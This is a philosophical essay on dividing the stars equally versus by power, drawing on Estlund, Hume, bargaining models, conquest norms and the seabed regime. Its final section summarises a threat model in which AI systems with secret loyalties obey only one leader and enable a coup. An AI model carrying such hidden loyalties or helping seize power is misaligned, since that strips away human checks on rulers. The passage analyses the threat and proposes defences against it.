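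The lack of an enforcer doesn't release A either. Estlund notes that we shouldn't cut off thieves' hands even if doing so would end theft, but that this doesn't make theft permissible. Similarly, the only guardian able to protect equal shares of space might be too dangerous to build, but A would have no more right to B's unprotected share than before.

### If greed is part of human nature

The Athenian envoys at Melos said that strong parties take what they can and that a law of nature makes them do it. Someone who agrees might say that A can't bring itself to hold back, even though only its selfishness prevents it.

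Estlund replies with the example of Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to take it to the dump and can't make himself care enough to do it. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, which Estlund sets aside as special cases. Nobody would conclude that Bill may dump his rubbish. If Nina made the same plea, then Kim, and eventually every human being, each would get the same answer, so it makes no difference if selfishness is universal. Estlund adds that if natural tendencies could cancel duties, cruelty would be permissible if people were cruel by nature.

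Some duties may still demand too much. Estlund discusses a scheme by the political theorist Joseph Carens in which everyone earns as much as they can and the government then equalises incomes through taxation. Taken literally, it would forbid parents from reading to their children at bedtime unless doing so made them more productive. Estlund accepts that this may be unreasonable, but if so, it is because reading to your children is worth doing, not because parents are inclined to do it. A strong party could similarly object to an equal division if its share were too small for something important, but this would be hard to argue if that share were a whole galaxy.

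People who fail to do their duty may also have an excuse. Estlund imagines someone who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge high above a canyon but is too frightened to do it. This person may deserve little blame, but still ought to have crossed. The excuse is much weaker if they would have crossed to save a cat, or would have crossed only for people of their own race. Similarly, terror of a rival's growing power might partly excuse a state for attacking, but a desire for more stars would not.

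Southwood (2015) disputes part of this argument in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, which argues that Estlund's objection to basing duties on human nature fails, though in a way that suggests a different defence of the same conclusion. The argument also doesn't refute a follower of Hobbes. Estlund thinks that people to whom we owe justice keep their claim on us even if we are not disposed to honour it, but a Hobbesian would say that without an enforcer, B never had a claim on A. So the argument shows that premise (3) doesn't follow from "ought implies can", but not that justice as mutual advantage is false.

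### Cohen on facts and rules

G. A. Cohen made a more general argument for separating justice from predictions. He claimed, in a sentence quoted in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, that facts can support a moral principle only because of some further principle that does not depend on facts. Suppose someone supports equal shares of the stars because unequal shares would cause wars. The fact about wars supports equality only if we ought to avoid wars. If we ought to avoid wars because they kill people, that relies on the principle that we should avoid causing deaths. Cohen thought that anyone who kept explaining why facts supported their principles would eventually reach a principle they would hold whatever the facts were. His claim was about what supports principles, not about how people come to believe them, which does require some experience of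 the world, as Crooked Timber's *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003) notes.

Cohen distinguished these fundamental principles from what he called rules of regulation, such as speed limits, which people adopt for their effects. According to Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009), Cohen thought that we should use our fundamental principles to evaluate the effects a rule would have, and that rules can also serve values other than justice. He counted stability among these other values. If a treaty that divides the galaxies equally would collapse within a year, that is a serious fault in the treaty as a rule of regulation, but it has no bearing on whether equal shares are just.

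Rawls, unlike Cohen, used stability to help judge conceptions of justice themselves. Many theorists fall between the two. Andrew Mason's *Just Constraints* (2004) describes a range of views, from the claim that an account of justice is adequate only if it explains how to put justice into practice, to the claim that principles of justice are logically independent of such questions.

Cohen's claim about facts is less damaging to the stability objection than it may seem. The philosopher Thomas Pogge distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must be true for the principle to apply. Justice as mutual advantage mentions facts about power, but somebody could hold it as a fundamental principle that is true whatever the facts are. A Hobbesian who does so can agree with Cohen about facts and still calculate each person's share from their weapons. However, the Hobbesian can no longer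 present the principle as a lesson of history. It is a moral claim about who deserves what, and the Hobbesian needs to give moral reasons for it.

Estlund doesn't rely on Cohen's general claim, because he only needs to show that people's bad motives don't determine what is just. He asks us to suppose that talented people naturally resented anyone less talented being as well off as they were, and stopped cooperating when this happened. It might then be wise to pay them more, but it would be strange to conclude that a perfectly just society pays people according to their talent. We can say the same about strong parties that resent having no more galaxies than weak ones.

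### People who try and fail

The political theorist David Wiens thinks Estlund is too quick to count people as able to do things. In *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, Wiens (2015) compares two people who set out to write a book. Danny stops after a week because it is harder than he expected. Claudia writes for a year before despair and lack of confidence make her give up, and the same thing happens each time she tries again. By Estlund's test, both are able to write a book, since they fail only because they give up. Wiens disagrees about Claudia. He proposes that people are able to do something only if they would tend to succeed after repeated good-faith attempts.

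He then applies this test to politics by imagining a paranoid dictator who punishes dissidents along with their families, in a society where people inform on their own relatives. Nobody knows that the dictator would give up power if two per cent of the population kept up a protest. Maggie is typical of the two per cent who most want to get rid of him. She sits down to tell her husband that she wants the dictator gone, but then wonders if he is an informant and says nothing. The same thing happens with her closest friend, and keeps happening for years. Wiens concludes that Maggie can't join a protest and that too few others can, so their society can't build a democracy and has no duty to. More generally, he thinks people have a duty to do something only if they are likely enough to find the motivation when they sincerely try.

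Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, answered with the example of Janna, who correctly believes she ought not to invest in apartheid South Africa. She holds out for a long time, missing tens of thousands of dollars in profits that she can afford to lose, but eventually invests. Since Janna made a sincere effort, Wiens's test implies that she was unable to keep her money out of South Africa and so had no duty to. Estlund finds this implausible.

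A strong party could easily be in Janna's position. It might keep an equal treaty for decades while the gains from breaking it grew, and then break it with real regret. Wiens's test seems to imply that it would have no duty to keep the treaty. He mentions that one could avoid results like this by saying that "ought implies can" applies to duties to act but not to duties to refrain. Estlund objects that this doesn't cover cruelty, because people can be cruel by doing nothing. But an equal division mostly requires a strong party not to take what others hold, and the reply would cover that duty.

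Wiens's argument is much more convincing about Maggie than it would be about the dictator, whose conduct Wiens treats as fixed. In a dispute over space, the people most like Maggie would be those who can't organise to resist a stronger party. If Wiens is right, they have no duty to secure their own equal shares. But he accepts that a democracy would be morally better than the dictatorship, even if nobody in Maggie's society has a duty to create one. By the same reasoning, an equal division could remain more just than its alternatives even if the people it would benefit couldn't bring it about.

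### Feasibility as a matter of degree

Estlund and Wiens both treat ability as a yes-or-no question. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, argues that a yes-or-no test is almost useless in politics. She first defines an outcome as feasible if some person or organised group can take an action with any chance of bringing it about. Suppose the grapes in a vineyard will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union could almost certainly pick them all in time, and one person working alone almost certainly could not. But if the lone picker has even a tiny chance, picking all the grapes is feasible in both cases. Lawford-Smith therefore prefers to ask *how* feasible an outcome is. The answer is one of several considerations when people decide what to do, including how good the outcome would be and how risky it is to pursue.

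In *Political Feasibility*, Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith use both a categorical test, which rules some things out, and a comparative one. They apply the tests to three levels of a political theory: its core principles, the institutions that would implement them, and the reforms that would create those institutions. An equal division of the stars might do well at one level and badly at another. Nothing about the principle is impossible, and people could probably design a register of claims, but the reform needed to get the great powers to accept the register might have only a small chance of success.

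Lawford-Smith also asks *who* could bring an outcome about, and she doesn't count a crowd of people with no way of making decisions together. By this standard, "humanity" can't divide the galaxies until it has an organisation that could agree to a division and carry it out. But people can gain abilities they now lack. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese, but she can take a class and learn it. At various points in history, someone could have asked whether abolishing slavery was feasible, and we now know that it was.

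If people can't secure equal shares now but could build institutions to secure them, they may have a duty to start building. Wiens, who attributes the idea to Gilabert and others, calls this a dynamic duty. He adds that people may lack the motivation to take even the first steps, in which case they may not have that duty either.

### When nobody can make the division hold

In the examples so far, at least one party could have kept the equal division and chose not to. Sometimes a party may be unable to enforce it. Suppose a group of small states drafts a treaty for equal shares but can do nothing to stop A from breaking it. Because ought implies can, the small states then have no duty to *guarantee* equal shares. But A's duty is not to take other people's shares, and the small states' weakness doesn't affect A's ability to fulfill it.

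A might say it is unable to keep the treaty because it doesn't control its own side. Its government may want to comply while its generals, or the companies that own its spacecraft, do not. Estlund holds that a society is able to meet a standard only if its members are able to do their parts. If a general could have obeyed orders but seized a star system anyway, then the country was able to comply, and the general is among those who did wrong.

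Fault is harder to assign when two parties each act badly because the other will. Estlund imagines a patient who will die unless one doctor, Slice, makes an incision and another, Patch, stitches it up. An incision without stitches would make the patient's death agonising. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice shouldn't cut if nobody will stitch, and Patch can't stitch if nobody has cut. Neither doctor seems to have had a duty to act differently, given what the other was doing, yet somebody has surely wronged the patient.

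Estlund's solution is what he calls a plural requirement. Under it, Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, Slice must cut if Patch is going to stitch, and both ought to happen. The requirement is not a duty of either doctor individually. Estlund admits that a moral requirement on nobody in particular is puzzling, but something like it may apply to two equally strong states when striking first gives an advantage. If each is certain that the other is about to attack, perhaps neither has a duty to refrain from attacking. It could still be true that both ought to keep the peace, and that the people who lose their shares in the war have suffered an injustice. Hobbes's laws of nature are similar, since they bind in conscience even when it isn't safe to act on them.

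This doesn't help a party with a decisive strategic advantage. Unlike Slice, who can't save the patient alone, a party that dominates everyone else can preserve an equal division by leaving it in place. It has no rival to fear, so it can't claim that holding back would be pointless or dangerous.

Suppose that over a million years, errors in the records and delays in communication would destroy all knowledge of who owned which galaxy, even if everyone tried their best to prevent it. Then "ought implies can" would defeat an equal division, because nobody could have a duty to maintain those particular shares. But shares that tracked power would fail for the same reason, since the cause would be distance and error, not the strength of any party.

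### Professor Procrastinate

If A ought to respect an equal division but won't, it doesn't follow that anyone should set one up. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept an invitation to review a book and then to write the review. He can do both, but if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. Should he accept?

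Jackson and Pargetter discuss Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book but would never write the review if he accepted. They think he ought not to accept, because they are actualists, who hold that people should choose whichever action would turn out best given what would in fact happen afterwards. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because he could accept and then write the review, and his laziness doesn't change his duty. Actualists have to say that he ought to both accept and write the review but ought not to accept, which sounds like a contradiction.

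Estlund takes no side between them, but argues that there is no contradiction. It can be good to have steak and steak sauce without it being good to have steak sauce alone. Similarly, a society can have a duty to set up an institution and comply with it, even if it ought not to set it up when nobody will comply. Estlund also thinks the duty to do both comes first. The professor has a reason to refuse only because he is going to neglect the review.

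For an equal treaty, the duty is both to sign and to comply. Suppose A says that it shouldn't sign because it would break the treaty within ten years. A possibilist will say that A should sign and keep its word. An actualist may agree that A shouldn't sign, but A would still be failing in its duty to sign and comply. Neither view allows A to use its own future breach as a reason to demand a larger share.

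A mediator drafting the treaty is predicting A's behaviour, whereas the professor is predicting his own, which he could change. Possibilists and actualists can both accept that people should take account of what others will do when they can't control it. If an equal treaty would provoke A into a war that killed millions, the mediator has a strong reason to propose something else, even if A would bear all the blame for the war.

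### When an equal division is worth the risk

Whether the mediator should propose an equal division depends on what the weaker party stands to gain and lose. Suppose an equal division gives the weaker party 50 units if it holds and 5 if it collapses. A power-tracking deal would give it 20 units for certain. If *p* is the chance that the equal division holds, the weaker party can expect

50*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 45*p*

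units from it. This is more than 20 only if *p* is greater than one third. If the equal division has a 20 per cent chance of holding, the weaker party can expect 14 units from it and would do better with the power-tracking deal. If it has a 50 per cent chance, the weaker party can expect 27.5 units and should prefer equality, even though the equal division is as likely to collapse as to hold. So someone who shows that an equal division will *probably* fail hasn't yet shown that it is not worth adopting.

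The threshold depends on how bad a collapse would be. If the weaker party would keep 15 units after a collapse instead of 5, the equal division would need only a one-in-seven chance of holding. The threshold also depends on whether the power-tracking deal could also collapse. If it could, and the weaker party would again be left with 5 units, the equal division is better whenever it is more than a third as likely to hold as the power-tracking deal. For example, if shifts in power gave the power-tracking deal a 60 per cent chance of lasting, the equal division would need only a 20 per cent chance.

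However, expected shares may not be the right measure. A weaker party that couldn't survive on 5 units might reasonably refuse to risk getting only 5 for a chance of 50. Even without such a cut-off, extra units may matter less to people who already have a lot. If a share has to be four times as large to be worth twice as much, the equal division needs a 46 per cent chance of holding to beat a guaranteed 20 units.

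There may also be a compromise better than either. The table shows three possible treaties with made-up chances of holding. Each would leave the weaker party with 5 units if it collapsed.

| Treaty | Weaker party's share if it holds | Chance that it holds | Weaker party's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-tracking | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Compromise | 35 | 80% | 29 |
| Equal | 50 | 40% | 23 |

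With these numbers, the compromise is best for the weaker party, followed by the equal division and then the deal that follows power. Comparisons like this are much easier if feasibility is a matter of degree. A yes-or-no test would count all three treaties as feasible and would not help the mediator choose between them.

The stability objection can still be good practical advice. Estlund himself says that a proposal for new institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. Anyone who proposes equal shares of space should therefore be able to say how likely the shares are to last, what would happen to the weakest people if they didn't, and what those people could get under a different proposal. If the answers are bad enough, the mediator should propose something else.

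That advice is for mediators and weaker parties, and it would be strange coming from A. A family may be wise to pay a ransom, but that doesn't entitle the kidnapper to the money. A could make the equal division safe by deciding to respect it. Then *p* would be close to 1, and the argument for giving A more would disappear.

The weaker party can also accept 20 units and still believe it deserves more. If it took the deal only because an equal division had a 20 per cent chance of holding, it has no reason to defend the terms as fair, and it can reasonably ask to reopen them if that chance later rises above one third. A would probably prefer a treaty that described the shares as just and final, but the weaker party has good reason to leave those words out.

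## Can norms restrain a party strong enough to break them?

A strong party that would gain by overturning an equal division might still leave it in place, because other people would stop the party or refuse to help. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow and blame each other for breaking. People who defend impartial shares by appealing to norms deny premise (2), the prediction that parties able to take more will take it. They argue that a party's strength depends on other people's willingness to work and fight for it, and that people are less willing to help with something they regard as theft.

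### Rulers depend on opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume was surprised by how easily a few people govern many. He thought force is always on the side of the governed because they outnumber their rulers, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He applied this even to tyrants, saying that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

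The opinions Hume had in mind were that a government is useful to its people, that a ruler has a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He accepted that rewards and fear also make people obey, but thought neither could create a ruler's authority in the first place. A tyrant acting alone can hurt only the people within his reach. Everyone else fears him because they expect others to carry out his orders.

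A government that wanted to seize a neighbour's star systems would need people to build its ships, crew them and pay for them. If enough of those people thought that the neighbour owned the systems, the government might fail to take them, even if its fleet was strong enough to win easily. In the bargaining model of war, the government's chance of winning would then depend partly on whether its own people thought the war was just.

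Opinion can also favour the conqueror. Hume observed that people acting as a faction will drop all honour and morality to serve their party, yet will stubbornly give their lives and money for a cause they believe is right. The Athenian generals at Melos had no reported difficulty getting their soldiers to besiege the island. A norm protects the weak from an army only if the soldiers accept it and think it covers the people they have been told to attack.

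Hume also gives a reason to doubt Buchanan's claim that rights come under pressure when they no longer match the distribution of power. He thought a government could last for several ages even if a group that owned much of the property had no share of power. That group would have no accepted pretext for claiming authority, and a public attached to its old constitution would not support it. But if the constitution gave the group even a small share of power, its members could gradually stretch it, as he thought the House of Commons had done in England. By this reasoning, a party that wants more than its share of the galaxies may be held back because it has no claim that others take seriously. A special vote in the body that runs the division could give it such a claim.

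### Why bystanders might help

Public opinion does little to restrain a ruler unless people act on it together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated this as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to choose. He argued that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their interest to respect the limits on their power, and that this interest depends on whether citizens would resist a violation together.

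An example shows why this is difficult. Suppose farmers and miners have 20 units each, and a ruler can take 10 from either group. Resisting costs a group 2 units and works only if both groups do it. If the ruler tries to take 10 from the farmers, the groups end up with these amounts.

| Who resists | Farmers | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 20 |
| Farmers only | 8 | 20 |
| Miners only | 10 | 18 |
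| Both | 18 | 18 |

The farmers would like both groups to resist, because the farmers would then have 18 units instead of 10. But the miners would have 20 units if they stayed out and 18 if they helped. The farmers know this, so they give up 10 units without a fight, even though the two groups together could have stopped the ruler at any time.

The miners have a better reason to help if they think they will be next. Let *q* be the chance that the ruler later takes 10 units from the miners if nobody stops him now, and let *r* be the chance that the farmers resist. If the miners stay out, they can expect 20 − 10*q* units. If they resist, they can expect 18 − 10*q*(1 − *r*), assuming that joint resistance stops the ruler for good. They do better by resisting when

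*qr* > 0.2

If the miners are certain to be next, they should resist as long as they think the farmers are more than 20 per cent likely to do the same. If they have only a 25 per cent chance of being next, they need to think the farmers are more than 80 per cent likely to resist. If their chance of being next is 20 per cent or less, they should stay out whatever the farmers do.

A ruler could change these numbers by sharing the proceeds. If he gives the miners 3 of the 10 units he takes from the farmers, the miners will resist only if *qr* is greater than 0.5. He can turn on the miners later. Similarly, a dominant state could seize one country's galaxies and offer a few to the neighbours.

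Weingast applied his theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which fits it well. In the early 1680s Charles II rewrote the charters of many towns to push the Whig party out of local government. The rival Tories went along because they gained from it. Charles's brother James II then turned on the Tories and gave many of their offices to Catholics and Protestant dissenters. Leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled after many of his officers deserted. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things no king could do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. From then on, Whigs and Tories could agree on when a king had broken the rules, even if they agreed about little else.

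### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

The Declaration of Rights mattered because each group will risk resisting only if it expects the other to see the same act as a violation. In the example, a vague rule lowers *r*. If the rule lets the ruler take whatever he needs for defence, he can take 10 units from the farmers and say there is a threat at the border. The miners may believe him, or may suspect that the farmers do, and either is enough to stop them from resisting.

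Violations are easier to recognise when shares are equal than when they follow power. If every party is due the same number of stars, the others can find out whether one has too many by counting. Under a treaty whose shares follow power, the strongest party can claim that the balance has shifted in its favour and that the treaty now allows it more. The others would have to estimate its strength to know whether it was cheating.

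This is an argument for simple rules more than for equal ones. A treaty that gave one party 87.5 per cent of the stars would be just as easy to check as an equal split, if the percentage never changed. Old borders are also easy to recognise, and Hume thought that age alone makes people believe in a right. A simple rule may also be less fair. A formula that corrected for each galaxy's distance would be fairer than equal numbers, but it would give a violator more to argue about.

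### Conquest since 1945

The norm against taking other countries' land by force is the best-studied case of a rule that strong states could break. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, argued that attempts to change borders by force had declined markedly over the previous half-century. Between 1951 and 2000, territory changed hands in 27 per cent of the conflicts Zacher counted, compared with 67 to 90 per cent in each earlier half-century (figures reported in O'Mahoney 2024, *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*).

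The decline may be much smaller. According to O'Mahoney, the political scientist Dan Altman applied the same coding criteria to every period and found that the later figure was 59 per cent. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman used a new dataset of conquest attempts and found that attempts to take *parts* of countries remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it, a strategy known as a fait accompli.

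Altman concludes that states now avoid aggression that is likely to cause a war, but are not comparably reluctant to change borders. He thinks most of the evidence for the norm's effect on conquest fails when checked against the new data. If he is right, the record supports the bargaining model better than it supports Hume. On that view, states leave their neighbours alone when conquest would mean a war with heavy losses, and a party that could win with few losses would have little reason to hold back.

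Other researchers have found more evidence that the territorial integrity norm matters. Hensel and Frederick, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, measured the norm's strength in several ways and found that, as it grew stronger, states made fewer new claims to territory and ended fewer existing claims by conquest. In *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009) used treaties to measure the norm over two centuries. General guarantees of territorial integrity were associated with less conflict over territory, but treaties that banned only taking territory by force were associated with more. The strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted the norm. The example of the farmers and miners would lead us to expect this, since a promise restrains a strong party mainly when bystanders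 are prepared to act on it.

These studies compare what happened when the norm was stronger or weaker, so they can't easily rule out other causes. Nuclear weapons and American military power also spread after 1945, and both made some wars of conquest more dangerous.

### Making conquered land worth less

Norms can affect a conqueror after the fighting as well as before it. After winning two battles against Austria, Frederick II of Prussia received rights over Silesia in a 1742 peace treaty, and other states later accepted the transfer. O'Mahoney contrasts this with Israel's victory in 1967, which gave it control of the West Bank, the Golan Heights, Gaza and the Sinai but led only to ceasefires and condemnation. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and no other country recognises the republic that Turkish Cypriots later declared in the north. As a result, the republic cannot trade directly with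 the European Union.

O'Mahoney counted 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which states considered refusing to recognise gains made by force. The refusal lasted in ten of them. He argues that states have stopped accepting war as a way to settle disputes, and that governments adapt by changing how they justify themselves. Russia, for example, called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", and defended its annexations by pointing to referendums instead of claiming a right of conquest. Even if Russia changed only its vocabulary, a government would have no reason to stage referendums unless someone's opinion mattered to it.

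*The Vanishing Peace*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, San Diego, argues that the norm has weakened the victor's outside option, which is what the victor can get without the loser's agreement. The outside option is another name for the disagreement point, so a norm can change what proponents of power-tracking shares treat as given. In the earlier bargaining model, A has a 0.8 chance of winning and expects 70 units from fighting, so it has a reason to overturn an equal division. If nobody recognises A's conquests and the 50 units it takes are worth half as much to it, A expects 50 units from fighting, the same as it gets from an equal division.

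It would be hard for a norm against recognizing conquests to halve their value. Conquered land loses value when other people won't trade with its new owner, invest there or accept its passports. The owner of a galaxy with its own energy, factories and AI systems might need none of this. Non-recognition would matter more early on, when a conqueror still bought parts and fuel from other countries.

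### Small seizures and empty places

Altman's findings about which territories states seize give reason to worry that a similar norm would not protect the stars. O'Mahoney reports that the share of conquest attempts aimed at unpopulated territory rose from 28 per cent before 1980 to 60 per cent afterwards, while the share aimed at undefended territory rose from 31 to 60 per cent. Almost every star system is unpopulated and undefended, and most would stay that way long after somebody had legal title to them.

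Small seizures are hard to resist for the same reason as the larger one the farmers and miners faced. If the ruler took 1 unit from the farmers, the two groups would have to spend 4 units between them to save it. Resistance would make sense only if they expected many more seizures. A state that quietly took one distant star a year could keep each loss too small to fight over.

This strategy can still go wrong. According to Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, his latest data cover 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. The book shows how miscalculated seizures of small territories set off many of the wars since 1945. It also attributes many seizures to concerns about image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. A government might therefore take a worthless star system because the seizure looked good at home, even if the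 bargaining model implied it should not.

### Recent attempts at larger conquests

States have sometimes enforced the norm against larger conquests. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out early the next year, which Kuwait could not have done alone. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States, and many governments worried about its control of oil. Enforcing the norm also served the interests of the United States, the strongest state.

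In Ukraine, the violator was a nuclear power. In October 2022, 143 members of the United Nations General Assembly voted to reject Russia's annexations. Western governments sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send their own armies to fight. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the invasion as an outlier because Russia tried to take an entire sovereign country, and warns that other powers will be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps part of Ukraine, particularly if other states recognise its gains. In the terms of the earlier example, bystanders lose much more than 2 units by joining the resistance to a nuclear power, so they limit what they do.

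Strong states can also weaken the norm without conquering territory themselves. In 2019 the United States recognised Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967. Most other governments still refused to do so, but a refusal is harder to keep up once there are exceptions.

### Whose shares a norm protects

The territorial norm protects existing borders, many of which resulted from earlier wars. It protects them even though Russia, Canada and the United States have far more land per person than Bangladesh. People can therefore coordinate around a division for long periods without an impartial reason for it. A similar norm could protect equal shares of space if they were already in place, but it would protect grossly unequal shares just as well.

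A norm can also restrain strong parties from attacking each other while leaving everyone else unprotected. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, examines limits on conquest in nineteenth-century imperialism. European powers observed such limits among themselves, but the limits did not protect many of the peoples they colonised in Africa and Asia, because the powers denied their sovereignty and did not count them as owners.

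If a few states or AI companies settled space, they could develop a similar etiquette, leaving each other's galaxies alone but not objecting when one of them cancelled the shares of people with no forces of their own. An equal division gives those people a claim everyone can see, but they still need a strong party to treat a violation of it as a violation against everyone.

### Sharing the deep seabed

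Countries already owned nearly all the land when the territorial norm developed. The deep seabed is a closer comparison to the stars, because governments tried to agree on how to share it before anyone had started mining it. Lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the ocean floor beyond national waters. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating this area as the common heritage of mankind, when only a few rich countries had any prospect of mining it.

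The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) adopted his idea. It barred states from claiming any part of the deep seabed and set up the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the financial benefits, with special attention to developing countries. One of its rules works like having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. An applicant proposes a site large enough for two mines and divides it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.

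Other terms were less attractive to countries with mining companies. The convention limited production, required companies to sell technology to the Enterprise, and allowed members to change the mining system later even if some of them objected. The United States under Ronald Reagan refused to sign. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and several other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. Some of these countries agreed not to license overlapping sites. By the end of 1993, 60 states had ratified, which was enough for the convention to take effect a year later. Nearly all were developing countries with little of the money or technology the scheme needed.

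In 1994, governments agreed to drop the limits on mining production, the compulsory sale of technology, and the requirement that member states finance the Enterprise's first mine. The agreement entitled the country with the largest economy to a seat on the Authority's council and gave groups of members with special interests, such as big consumers of the minerals, the power to block decisions. Most industrial countries then joined.

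This is closer to the renegotiation that Buchanan predicted than to a seizure. The powerful countries had a good alternative to joining, so they got better terms. But the convention still barred states from claiming the seabed, reserved sites for developing countries and provided for sharing the revenue. A division based purely on power would have given landlocked and poor countries nothing, since they could not have mined the seabed.

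The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it. On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, bypassing the Authority. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. The Authority's secretary-general and the Chinese government objected that such mining would violate international law. The Authority's council then ended its July 2025 session without finishing the rules for commercial mining. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American agency responsible for the permits, introduced a combined procedure for exploration and mining applications. The United States is still outside the convention, so two systems now offer rights to the same seabed.

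Before 2025, companies had little reason to mine with or without permission, because metal prices were often low and the equipment was expensive. The long wait therefore doesn't show that the norm was strong. The order is better evidence of the norm's strength, because it came when demand for battery metals and rivalry with China had made the seabed more valuable. The strongest country stopped following the scheme's rules when they began to harm its interests, much as premise (2) predicts.

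The American permits may still not be enough. The Metals Company has relied on Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, to collect the rocks, and on a Japanese company to process them. Switzerland and Japan are both parties to the convention, which forbids its members to recognise mining rights acquired outside it. If their governments enforced that duty, the company might have to find other partners. If they ignored it, the convention would lose much of its force without anyone voting to change it. As Hume would expect, the value of the permits depends partly on whether people outside the American government's control are willing to help.

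### How far bargainers use their advantage

People bargaining over money exploit their advantage less than standard theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had people divide a sum with a series of opponents. In each game, the experimenters randomly drew how much each person would receive if they failed to agree, and told both people these amounts and the total.

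In one version, the Nash demand game, the two people each named a share at the same time. They received what they asked for if the total was large enough to cover both demands, and otherwise received only their disagreement payoffs. In the other version, they could bargain more freely. In both versions, people responded to changes in their own and their opponent's disagreement payoffs only about half as much as theory predicts. This was true in early and late rounds and when the researchers moderately changed the stakes.

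Suppose two people are dividing 100 units and will get 40 and 10 if they disagree. A common prediction is that they start from those amounts and split the remaining 50 equally, which gives 65 and 35. If they respond only half as much to the difference in their disagreement amounts, they end up with 57.5 and 42.5. The stronger person still gets more, but the gap is 15 units instead of the predicted 30.

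Anbarci and Feltovich showed that standard models of self-interest cannot explain this, even if they allow for risk aversion, but a simple model in which people also care what the other person gets can explain the main results. So bargainers who could see exactly how strong they were apparently also gave some weight to fairness.

This effect would help protect an equal division only when one side is moderately stronger. In the bargaining model of war, a half-sized response to power would give A 60 units when its chance of winning was 0.7. A also expects 60 from fighting, so it would have no reason to attack. But when its chance of winning was 0.8, the same response would give it only 65 units, compared with 70 from fighting. Fairness would then require A to accept 5 units less than it could expect from war, rather than just a smaller share of the gain from peace.

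Governments may also behave differently from people in a laboratory. The experimenters assigned each person's advantage at random, so nobody had earned it. A company that spent decades developing its AI systems might feel entitled to everything they could win. Participants also couldn't use a fallback payoff to destroy their opponents, and they weren't bargaining for millions of citizens who expected them to win.

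### When a ruler no longer needs people

Hume's argument assumes that a ruler depends on people who have opinions. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow commanded the army and the KGB, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. A ruler with AI soldiers might not face such a refusal.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that people who seize or abuse power have always needed others to cooperate, and argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later puts in charge of its weapons. A small group with exclusive access to the best systems could have the equivalent of a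 huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers without recruiting anyone.

Workers, like soldiers, would lose influence. A government that depends on taxes from wages has to keep people working, and a general strike can bring it down. If AI systems and robots produced nearly everything, a strike would take very little from the government. Hume thought one man's strength could not reach far unless others believed in his authority, but this would no longer be true of someone whose machines carried out every order.

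Suppose that in the example of the farmers and miners, the two groups succeed only with probability *s* even when both resist. The miners then do better by resisting only when *qrs* > 0.2. If AI soldiers reduce *s* below 0.2, the miners should stay at home even if they are certain to be next and completely trust the farmers. Knowing that the ruler had broken the rules would not change what anyone did.

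This is the most serious objection to relying on norms, because the evidence about borders, the seabed and bargaining all comes from people who needed one another. How strong it is depends on how completely AI replaces people. A country with AI soldiers might still import chips or need human engineers to maintain its power stations. Rival states might have their own AI systems. A state could therefore stop needing its own citizens while still depending on foreigners, or the reverse.

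Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose acting while leaders still need people. They want AI developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and to build systems that refuse to help. They also want outside experts to inspect AI systems for secret loyalties, and strong security to stop anyone from tampering with the systems later. Several groups would have access to the most advanced capabilities, and governments would avoid giving one person control over all military AI. Systems that refuse to help seize power would be, in Hume's terms, artificial guards with something like the scruples that sometimes made human guards disobey.

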